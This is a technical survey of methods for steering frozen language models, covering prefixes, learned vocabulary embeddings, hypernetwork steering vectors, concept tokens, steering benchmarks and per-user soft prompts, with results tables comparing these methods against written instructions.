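Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, measured what happens when two attributes are combined. They used prefixes of ten positions for a frozen GPT-2 medium, and first changed how the individual prefixes are trained. An ordinary prefix for positive sentiment learns only from positive reviews, so nothing stops it from making negative reviews more likely as well. Qian and colleagues trained the prefixes for all the labels together and added a second loss:

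L_d = −log [ p(x | y) / Σ p(x | y′) ]

Here x is a review, y is its label, and the sum runs over all the labels. If a positive review is three times as probable with the positive prefix as with the negative one, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If it is equally probable with both, the loss is 0.69. Training can lower this loss by making the review more probable with the right prefix or less probable with the wrong one. A word such as "film" that both prefixes make equally probable cancels out, so the second loss does not train the prefixes to imitate the style of film reviews. The usual loss, which has four times the weight, still trains them to do so.

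The table gives the percentage of texts with the wanted attribute, according to a classifier, with perplexity in brackets.

| Attribute | Base model | Written sentence before the prompt | Ordinary prefix | Contrastive prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 43.8 (13.6) | 71.6 (15.5) | 65.1 (14.1) | 79.9 (14.3) |
| Positive | 56.2 (13.6) | 74.4 (15.4) | 75.5 (13.7) | 83.3 (14.0) |
| AG News topics | 25.0 (14.1) | 69.7 (15.4) | 85.5 (24.3) | 91.6 (22.7) |
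| DBpedia topics | 7.2 (14.1) | 46.6 (16.4) | 56.5 (25.2) | 90.3 (35.4) |

The second loss helped most with DBpedia, where each prefix must be distinguished from 13 others, but it also raised perplexity by 41 per cent. For sentiment, it barely raised perplexity. Written sentences such as "This is a negative review:" worked far better than the single word that Yu and colleagues had put before their prompts. A written cue could therefore steer even GPT-2 if it looked like the start of a real text.

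Human raters compared completions from several methods and picked the best-written one. On AG News topics they chose the contrastive prefix 54 per cent of the time and the written sentence 29 per cent, although the written sentence had led to lower perplexity. Qian and colleagues found that texts from the written sentence were more repetitive. On sentiment, raters chose the contrastive prefix 22 per cent of the time and the written sentence 38 per cent. The raters saw no texts from ordinary prefixes or a fine-tuned model, and Qian and colleagues report no diversity scores.

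### Sentiment and topic at the same time

Qian and colleagues then tried to control sentiment and DBpedia topic together. In one setup, they trained the sentiment and topic prefixes separately and placed one of each before the text. In the other, they trained the prefixes jointly. No corpus had both labels, so in joint training a second network, built on GPT-2, predicted the missing label of each example. Each cell gives the result for negative texts, then positive texts.

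| Method | Right sentiment (%) | Right topic (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.5 / 41.5 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 14.1 / 14.1 |
| Written sentence | 75.1 / 66.7 | 44.1 / 43.6 | 18.3 / 18.3 |
| Prefixes trained separately | 66.0 / 81.8 | 64.9 / 71.2 | 18.2 / 16.8 |
| Prefixes trained jointly | 81.2 / 88.9 | 76.9 / 73.1 | 41.3 / 38.5 |

Separately trained prefixes can work together, but imperfectly. The generated text had the right topic 90 per cent of the time with a topic prefix alone, but only 65 to 71 per cent of the time when a sentiment prefix was added. This drop is consistent with the dilution in the soup example. The order of the two prefixes made no difference, as the attention formula predicts.

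Joint training improved control but more than doubled perplexity. Qian and colleagues consider the loss of linguistic quality acceptable. The topic prefix alone had a perplexity of 35.4, so much of the increase may come from a more encyclopedic style. Without human ratings of the combined texts, it is hard to say whether readers would find them worse.

### A new word for a frozen model

Two prefixes placed side by side can't influence each other, because their keys and values are fixed in advance. But the model processes a vector trained at the input layer together with the words around it, including "and" and "not". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed adding such vectors to a model's vocabulary as new words, partly so that people could combine them with ordinary language.

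In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google chat model with 4 billion parameters. They added one new word per concept and trained only its embedding. The embedding is effectively a single-vector soft prompt placed inside a sentence, as in "Give me a [new word] answer". In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) found that the method also works on larger frozen models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters.

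Each training example had a question, an answer that showed the concept and an answer typical of Gemma's normal behaviour. The loss has two parts. The first falls when the new word raises the probability of the concept answer relative to the normal answer, compared with the original model. The second falls when the concept answer becomes more probable than it was in the original model. Without the second part, training could reduce the first just by making the normal answer very improbable.

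Hewitt and colleagues trained each word on 700 questions, with three sampled answers per question, and tested it on 100 others. They measured how far the word moved Gemma's answers from its normal ones towards the training answers, as a percentage of the gap between the two. A score of 100 per cent means the new answers matched the training data, and a higher score means they went beyond it.

| Concept | Normal answers | Training answers | Gap closed | Gap closed with the usual loss |
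|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 4% |
| Short | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 103% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 99% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 30% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 65% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 110% |
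| Average | | | 92% | 70% |

Comparing good and bad examples helped here, as it had with contrastive prefixes. Alignment functions use the usual loss, so they might also benefit from adding this comparison.

With the word for long answers, responses averaged about 1,040 words, far short of the target. A detailed written instruction to be exhaustive closed only 39 per cent of the gap, so the limitation may be in Gemma rather than in the single vector.

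In a harder test, Hewitt and colleagues used five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The concepts included references to islands and to payments. An AI judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Average fluency was between 1.97 and 2.00 for all five concepts. Instruction-following averaged between 1.83 and 1.93 for four of them but only 1.56 for payments. The word learned for payments brought the concept into every answer, but evidently often made the model answer the question less well. Its overall score was 1.54, compared with 1.72 for a written description of the concept.

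The high fluency is encouraging but not surprising. Gemma wrote the training answers in response to a written description of each concept, so the new word was not trained on text in another corpus's style. The judge could also miss small losses in fluency because it had only three possible grades, and Hewitt and colleagues did not measure diversity.

### Combining and negating new words

A new word trained in a single sentence might work only in that sentence. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also trained versions with varied requests, some of them negated, such as "Give me an answer which is not …". None of these requests contained two new words. In a third version, they also penalised embeddings that grew too large. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed, averaged over five concepts.

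| Request in the test | One training request | Varied requests | Varied requests and size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 101 | 94 | 106 |
| One word, several phrasings | 75 | 96 | 105 |
| One word, negated | 76 | 89 | 91 |
| Two words | 52 | 76 | 54 |
| Two words, one negated | 80 | 76 | 89 |

Words trained on a single request lost a quarter of their effect when the phrasing varied and about half when two were used together. Varied training largely fixed the loss from phrasing and reduced the loss from combining words, although these versions also trained for about ten times as many steps. The size penalty helped except when two words were used together, where it removed nearly all the improvement. Some pairs were also hard to satisfy, because an answer can't easily be both a refusal and factually wrong.

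The scores for negation look better than they are. The score for a negated concept is 100 minus the percentage of the gap closed, so a model that ignored the new word completely would get 100. The 76 in the first column means that answers still moved 24 per cent of the way towards the concept the user had asked to avoid.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found similar problems with Mistral 7B. They trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children, each with a single request. Used alone, the word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap and the word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2 per cent. Used together, they closed 84.5 and 23.4 per cent, so brevity largely displaced the child-friendly style. The combination also scored lowest on accuracy and relevance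 of all the methods tested.

One solution is to train on combinations. Hewitt and colleagues jointly trained three words, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers to which a Gemini model assigns higher probability. The training data included requests for two or all three at once. On requests for all three, the combined success score was 0.48, against 0.39 for Gemma with five examples in its prompt instead. For short answers alone, the examples worked better, scoring 0.92 against 0.74. But having to list combinations in advance removes much of the appeal of separate words, because the number of combinations doubles with each new attribute.

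Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, instead train a separate vector to combine behaviours. They first learn one vector for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. Training adjusts each vector until the frozen model, given a question and the vector, assigns nearly the same probabilities to the answer as it does when given the question and the written instruction. They then freeze these vectors and learn one more, which stands for "and" and is placed between two behaviour vectors. They train it to reproduce the model's output when given both written instructions. A penalty keeps the "and" vector from pointing in the same direction as any behaviour vector.

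Radevski and colleagues tested whether the "and" vector had a general meaning by leaving four behaviours out of its training, including answering in German and using title case. Each of the four had its own trained vector, and "and" still worked with them. It also worked in requests for three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. Without it, the vectors combined much less well. The tests covered properties that a program can check, such as length, language and capital letters. Sentiment and style may be harder to combine, because they affect the choice of nearly every word.

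Berthon and colleagues use varied training data, instead of a special "and", to make skills combinable. They train a new word for a skill on examples that all require that skill along with many other skills the model already has, so the word only has to encode what the examples share. Words trained separately this way worked together without further training, first on operations with strings of digits and then on a natural-language benchmark.

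### Can the model describe its new word?

Because the new word belongs to the vocabulary, a user can ask the model what it means. Gemma described wrong-answer responses as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had never been trained on a description of the word. To check these descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked 12 questions about each word, had a Gemini model condense the replies into an instruction, and gave Gemma that instruction in place of the word. On average, the instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 92 per cent for the words themselves. For frequent use of "like", the instruction closed only 32 per cent.

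Single synonyms were much less reliable, and the most common one closed an average of 25 per cent of the gap. When asked for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, Gemma oddly listed "lack", but asking it for "a lack answer" still reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also made a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer more briefly.

Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the word an embedding was copied from rather than the attribute it was trained on. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The one for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". A new word can evidently control the output while keeping much of the meaning of the word it was copied from.

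### From a written description to a steering vector

Every new word still needs its own training. HyperSteer (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the promise of the alignment function, since one trained network accepts any description of an attribute. The network is a copy of the Gemma 2 model it steers, without the last few layers. It takes in a description, such as "references to legal terminology", and a small final network turns the copy's last internal state into a steering vector. The frozen Gemma model adds this vector to its activations in layer 20 at every position in the text.

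In the best version, the network also receives the frozen model's activations for the user's prompt through additional attention layers, so the vector for legal terminology can differ between a recipe and a question about geometry. Training uses answers written by GPT-4o-mini and the usual loss, and updates only the copy.

Sun and colleagues trained on about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 prompts for each, and tested on 500 of these descriptions and 500 new ones. The score is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

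| Method | Gemma 2 2B, new descriptions | Gemma 2 2B, trained descriptions | Gemma 2 9B, new descriptions | Gemma 2 9B, trained descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt text | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Written instruction | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
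| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.71 | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | – | 0.60 |
| Separately trained steering vectors | – | 0.51 | – | 0.63 |

On new descriptions, the best version of HyperSteer kept 82 per cent of its score with the 2B model and 86 per cent with the 9B model. It also beat steering vectors that had each been trained for the specific concept. It roughly matched a written instruction on trained descriptions but scored lower than one on new descriptions. Sun and colleagues don't report fluency separately, so we can't tell from these scores whether the steered text was as well written as the base model's.

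The score on new descriptions depended heavily on the number of training descriptions. It rose by roughly the same amount each time that number grew by the same factor, from 10 up to all 16,000. Yu and colleagues trained their alignment functions on two sentiments, four news topics or 14 encyclopedia categories. Those are very few examples for learning a general rule that turns words into vectors, so the success with "military" looks more like a lucky choice of word than a dependable ability.

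Like an alignment function, HyperSteer trains a network to turn words into vectors for a frozen model, but its vector has no key for the text to attend to. Instead, the model adds the vector at full strength at every position, so it takes no attention away from the prompt and doesn't fade as the text gets longer. This includes positions where the vector isn't wanted, and Sun and colleagues suggest that choosing positions more carefully could reduce side effects.

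HyperSteer's network is also far larger than an alignment function. For the 2B model, the best version has 99.8 per cent as many parameters as the model it steers, which loses most of the savings from freezing that model. The network must also compute a new vector for every prompt.

### Learning an attribute from its definition

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, learn a representation of a concept from definitions of it, without using texts labelled as examples of the behaviour. They replace the concept's name with a new word throughout the definitions, then train only that word's embedding to make the definitions more predictable to a frozen Llama 3.1 8B.

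One of their concepts was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. They trained the new word on eight definitions written by GPT-5, then had Llama reply to 306 answers from children learning English, 215 of which contained errors. The percentages in the table are based on human labels.

| Instruction to Llama | Errors recast | Errors corrected explicitly | Correct answers "corrected" anyway |
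|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of correction | 23.3 | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Use the new word's technique | 62.3 | 26.0 | 53.9 |
| Avoid the new word's technique | 20.5 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Use "recasting" | 16.7 | 78.1 | 70.3 |
| Use "recasting", with all eight definitions | 94.0 | 5.6 | 90.1 |

The new word produced much more recasting than the real word, which Llama mostly responded to with explicit correction. Negating the new word also worked, reducing total corrections of errors from 47 per cent with no instruction to 28 per cent. Unlike the negation scores for Gemma, these have a proper baseline.

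Including the full definitions produced the most recasting, but Llama then asked the required follow-up question 63 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent with the new word. A compact vector can therefore interfere less with other instructions than a long text on the same subject.

The results were weaker for a word trained on definitions of hallucination, meaning false answers that sound plausible. On 1,000 trivia questions, telling Llama not to produce what the word describes reduced false answers from 28.7 to 21.9 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1 to 17.6 per cent, because Llama more often declined to answer. The instruction "Do not generate hallucinations" reduced false answers slightly more, to 19.1 per cent.

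Sastre and Rosá also trained a word on a long invented article about a tower in Montevideo. Llama treated the word as the name of a famous Uruguayan landmark and could use it in jokes and analogies, but it made up the tower's height, dates and architect. They have not yet tested several such words in one prompt.

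## How do learned representations compare with written instructions on recent models?

Putting the word "positive" in front of a prompt had little effect on GPT-2's output. Models trained to follow instructions usually produce what the prompt requests, so learned representations now need to be compared with written instructions, which require no further training, as well as with fine-tuned models. In tests on recent models, written instructions usually give a better balance between control and quality when the attribute is easy to describe. The case for learned representations is stronger when the attribute is hard to describe, when the operator wants to adjust its strength, or when a service has to store information about each of many users.

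A written instruction, like a learned prefix, works through attention. If it comes first, it produces keys and values in every layer, and later tokens attend to them. Storing those keys and values as a prefix would give the same output, so the best possible prefix is at least as good as the best instruction with the same number of tokens. But a prefix has to be learned from a limited set of examples and may pick up the style of the training corpus, whereas an instruction draws on what the model learned from a wide variety of requests.

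### Early tests on instruction-trained models

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tested control methods from the GPT-2 period on models with about 7 billion parameters. Human raters scored the output from 1 to 10. When Mistral Instruct was simply asked to continue a text positively, it scored 8.11 for positive sentiment and 7.44 for fluency. NeuroLogic, the better of two methods that adjust the same model's output probabilities, scored 7.53 and 7.24. Continuations that Ashok wrote scored 8.04 and 7.48.

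The instruction also worked better for topic control. It scored 7.89 for world news, compared with 7.21 for the best control method, on the 20 openings that Dathathri and colleagues had used for GPT-2.

These differences are modest, since the ordinary Mistral model scored 7.26 for positive sentiment with no control. Instructions also failed badly on some exact requirements. Mistral Instruct complied 12 per cent of the time when asked for exactly five words. Ashok and Póczos left prefixes to future work, so their results don't directly show how learned vectors perform.

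### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared written instructions with learned methods on the chat-trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each test used 500 concepts taken from the labels of a sparse autoencoder. The learned methods trained on 72 answers expressing each concept, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. A language model turned each concept's description into a prompt that served as the written instruction. The score is the harmonic mean from 0 to 2 that Sun and colleagues later used for HyperSteer. The table averages the results over the two layers tested in each model.

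| Method | Original weights | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Frozen | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to internal states) | Frozen | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts | All updated | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Frozen, with trained additions | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | Frozen | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | Frozen | 0.24 | 0.24 |

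LoReFT matched the instruction on the smaller model. On the larger model, the instruction scored 50 per cent higher than it had on the smaller one, while LoReFT scored only 8 per cent higher. This is presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, a skill that learned methods don't automatically benefit from. Increasing the strength of the steering vectors always lowered the rating for following the user's request.

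Many of the autoencoder's labels describe particular words or phrases, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about tone or personal style. It may also have underestimated some of the weaker methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used training examples to help choose and label the autoencoder's components, and their method scored close to LoRA. But LoRA itself had scored well below the written instruction on the 9B model.

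### SteerScope

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SteerScope, which tests for a much wider range of damage. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, again with 500 concepts. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair expressing the concept and the other avoiding it. They tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because of its cost.

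SteerScope has 15 measures. One is how strongly the concept appears in the output. Eleven cover side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the request
- knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and following checkable instructions
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

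The table gives results for English prompts with up to 50 concepts. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2. "Gain" is the increase in concept expression, and the losses are decreases in relevance and fluency. Full fine-tuning covers 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model.

| Method | 2B: gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | 9B: gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
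|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
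| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Prompting with the instruction written for each concept reduced relevance and fluency very little on either model. A-PSR, the strongest steering method overall, learns a direction in every layer and varies the steering strength from token to token. Its training uses the same written instruction. It expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but with larger losses in relevance and fluency.

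LoReFT did better than full fine-tuning on all three measures with both models, which supports freezing the model, but not as a general rule. On the 2B model, ReFT-r1 and HyperSteer left every original weight unchanged and still lost more fluency than full fine-tuning, while LoRA lost less than any learned method in the table that kept the model frozen. The full fine-tuning figures also come from few concepts and a single learning rate. Joshi and colleagues showed with Qwen2.5-7B that a different rate can preserve much more of a model's existing abilities.

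The wording of the instruction also mattered. The fixed instruction was to bring in the concept even where it made no sense. The 9B model did so, and its relevance loss was 13 times as large as with the more careful instruction.

Yang and colleagues combined the eleven side effects by expressing each change as a share of its scale and averaging them. A-PSR worsened this average by 11 percentage points on the 2B model and 12 on the 9B model, while raising concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points. No steering method had more effect than the instruction written for the concept without also having more side effects. For methods with adjustable strength, effect and side effects generally rose together.

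An average could hide a method that excels on the measures a particular user cares about, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the comparison with a million random sets of weights for the eleven side effects. In more than 99.8 per cent of cases, no other method beat the instruction on both effect and side effects. When the random weights favoured a few measures, this was still true in 89 per cent of cases for the 2B model and 92 per cent for the 9B model.

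When trained on all 144 answers per concept, A-PSR beats the instruction on AxBench's narrower score, which combines only concept, relevance and fluency. In the English test, A-PSR improved this score by an average of 0.95 on the 2B model and 1.18 on the 9B model, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for the instruction. In a separate test with only 24 answers per concept, A-PSR did worse than the instruction, which needs no examples, improving the score by 0.63 and 0.91 compared with 0.79 and 1.06.

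### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish without retraining. The concepts usually still appeared, but the answers often got worse. For example, HyperSteer's gain in concept expression on the 2B model stayed at about 0.8, but its relevance loss rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its fluency loss from 0.16 to 0.45. Of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English on that model, 11 had larger relevance losses in the other languages and 9 had larger fluency losses.

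The change of language harmed the instruction's output much less. On the 2B model, the instruction's relevance loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20, and its fluency loss stayed below 0.02. Unlike most steering methods, full fine-tuning showed almost no change in its losses, but its gain in concept expression fell from 1.17 to 0.88. Judged on concept expression alone, HyperSteer would have seemed unaffected by the change of language, although its writing suffered more.

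### Do these results apply to soft prompts and prefixes?

Neither benchmark includes soft prompts, prefixes or alignment functions. Most of the frozen-model methods they test add something to the internal activations, often at every position, and can push them far from their usual values. The omitted methods instead supply vectors that the model attends to, so the benchmarks are indirect evidence about them.

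LoReFT is the method most similar to prefixes. In SteerScope, it edits the internal states at the first five and last five positions of the prompt, in four layers. It affects later words mainly through their attention to those positions. Its fluency loss on the 2B model was among the smallest for a learned method, which is mildly encouraging for prefixes.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains steering vectors that act only on the prompt, gives two reasons for leaving prefix-tuning out of its comparison. The first is that changing the output of attention layers generally works less well than changing the model's running internal state. The second is that attention to a prefix weakens the model's original signals and may harm its abilities. The second reason can't be decisive. A written instruction also takes attention from the rest of the text, yet the instructions written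 for each concept in SteerScope did little harm to relevance or fluency, so the harm must depend on which keys and values the prefix contains.

The learned words in Hewitt and colleagues' work provide some direct evidence, since each is effectively a one-vector soft prompt. On four of the five AxBench concepts, the learned word's overall score was within 0.03 points of the written description's. But the researchers used that same description to generate the training answers, so the test doesn't show how the two compare when the examples come from film reviews or a user's emails.

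### Where a sentence falls short

Instructions work better for adding a concept than for removing one. Macocco and colleagues gave models prompts designed to provoke toxic language. Written requests to avoid it, and LoRA trained on harmless continuations, reduced toxicity less than methods that alter activations. The activation methods had reduced fluency when used to add concepts, and they were much less effective on instruction-trained models than on the same models without that training.

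The strength of a written instruction also can't be set on a continuous scale. An operator can write "slightly positive" or "very positive", but how much the output differs depends on the model. A learned vector can be multiplied by any number, though this is useful only if intermediate settings produce good text. SteerScope suggests that stronger settings usually make the text worse in some way.

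Steering vectors may not capture attributes that are hard to put into words, even though learning from examples should have an advantage over written instructions there. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested steering vectors for many style traits on two models. Bullet points, a formal tone and step-by-step answers were among the easiest traits to produce, and all three are easy to request in a sentence. Tweet style, rhyme and screenplay form were among the hardest. Some vectors had little effect or made the text incoherent.

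### One vector per user

A person's way of writing is perhaps the best example of an attribute without a name. A service could describe each user in words or store a small learned representation for each one. Several groups have tried using learned representations of users with frozen models.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, placed three vectors in front of the text embeddings of Qwen3-8B. One is the same for everyone, one depends on the request and one represents the user. To get the user's vector, the system writes a short profile from the user's past texts, encodes it with a frozen sentence encoder and passes the result through a small trained network. This resembles an alignment function that takes a profile as input instead of an attribute word.

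Training compares a text the user wrote, y⁺, with one that Qwen3 wrote for the same request, y⁻. With r for the amount by which the vectors raise a text's log-probability, the loss is

−log σ( β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] )

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. With β = 1, suppose the vectors raise the user's text by 2 and Qwen3's text by 1. The loss is then 0.31. If they raise both equally, it is 0.69, so simply making headlines more probable brings no benefit. But the loss can't tell one person's habits from features that all human-written headlines share and Qwen3's headlines lack. Some corpus style can therefore still enter the vectors.

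The table compares the results with other ways of personalising the same model. It uses ROUGE-1, which measures how much the model's output overlaps with the words the user wrote.

| Method | News headlines | Paper titles | Rewritten tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.146 | 0.426 | 0.497 |
| User's past texts in the prompt | 0.165 | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 0.164 | 0.415 | 0.507 |
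| Separate trained adapter per user | 0.152 | 0.426 | 0.498 |
| Song and colleagues' vectors | 0.167 | 0.463 | 0.523 |

The learned vectors did best on all three tasks, though they barely beat the best text in the prompt for headlines and titles. They also did better than a separate adapter for each user and used much less storage.

Song and colleagues then added instructions such as "write in a warm, humorous style". These often overrode the user's own habits, especially when they concerned tone. The new method came first or second in over 80 per cent of the combinations of style, task and measure. An operator can strengthen or weaken the personal element by scaling the user's vector. Scaling it to zero doesn't restore the base model, because the other two vectors remain and the zero vector still occupies a position.

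The main measures were word overlap and ratings of personalisation and adherence to the style. None of these tests fluency, and a short headline or title would show little about it.

### Personality from a person's own posts

*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) represents each person in the training data with a list of 128 learned numbers instead of a written profile. Cho and Cheong trained these numbers together with a network that expands them into a soft prompt of 24 vectors for the frozen Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One loss raised the probability of each person's own posts. A second loss required each post to be more probable, by a fixed margin, with its author's vectors than with another person's. The second loss cancels what all the posts have in common, as the second loss for contrastive prefixes does, but the first still rewards general forum style.

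For a new person, an encoder predicts the 128 numbers from the posts. Another 60 training steps, which take about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, can then improve them.

Cho and Cheong tested 360 new people. They asked the model questions, such as what it would do on arriving at a party where it knew almost no one, and used classifiers trained on human posts to infer personality from the answers. The table shows results for the 120 people with Myers–Briggs labels. The measure, AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

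| What the model received | Everyday questions | Interview questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors, after the extra steps | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| Learned vectors, from the encoder alone | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| Description of the person's traits | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| Summary of ten posts | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Five posts in the prompt | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Another person's vectors | 0.499 | 0.468 |
| Nothing | 0.528 | 0.556 |

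The poor results with another person's vectors show that the gain came from matching the right person and not merely from disturbing the model. The learned vectors also kept a smaller lead when Cho and Cheong measured the answers with a text encoder unrelated to authorship, scoring 0.686 on interview questions compared with 0.645 for the best written alternative.

However, the written prompts contained only five posts or a summary of ten, while the encoder could use up to 32 posts and the extra steps trained directly on the person's posts. On two other sets of people, labelled for the "Big Five" traits, every method gave weak results and none was consistently best. The Myers–Briggs labels were self-reported by forum users, and the classifiers may partly have recognised favourite topics.

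Cho and Cheong report no fluency scores, but they mention that without a penalty on the size of the 128 numbers, those numbers drifted to values the expanding network had not been trained on, and the generated text got worse.

### The cost of long histories and new models

Putting a user's history into the prompt as text takes up memory for its keys and values, and every new token must attend to all of them. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the history as a small table of vectors, which a network shared by all users turns into a soft prompt suited to the current request. With frozen Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the memory for keys and values more than 64-fold. On one test of remembering users' preferences, the method was up to 8.8 per cent more accurate than LoRA, and on another it matched LoRA with 120 times fewer trainable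 parameters. With histories of 128,000 tokens, it was also more accurate than placing the whole text in the prompt. These results don't show how well the model writes.

The stored representation can be even smaller. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), all users share one soft prompt, and each user has one number per prompt vector, which multiplies that vector. With a soft prompt of 20 vectors, a user's entire representation is 20 numbers. By contrast, *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) changes the original model, merging a LoRA for the task into its weights before learning a prefix for each user.

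A written profile can go into a new model's prompt unchanged, but all these vectors work only with the model they were trained for. *Don't Start Over* (2026) points out that when a service replaces its model, thousands or millions of personal soft prompts become useless at once, and retraining them all could be too expensive. Cho and Cheong tried reusing their 128 numbers with Llama 3.1 8B by training only a new expanding network. The AUC was 0.592 with the right person's numbers and 0.492 with someone else's, so the numbers still conveyed some of the personality, but less than with Qwen.
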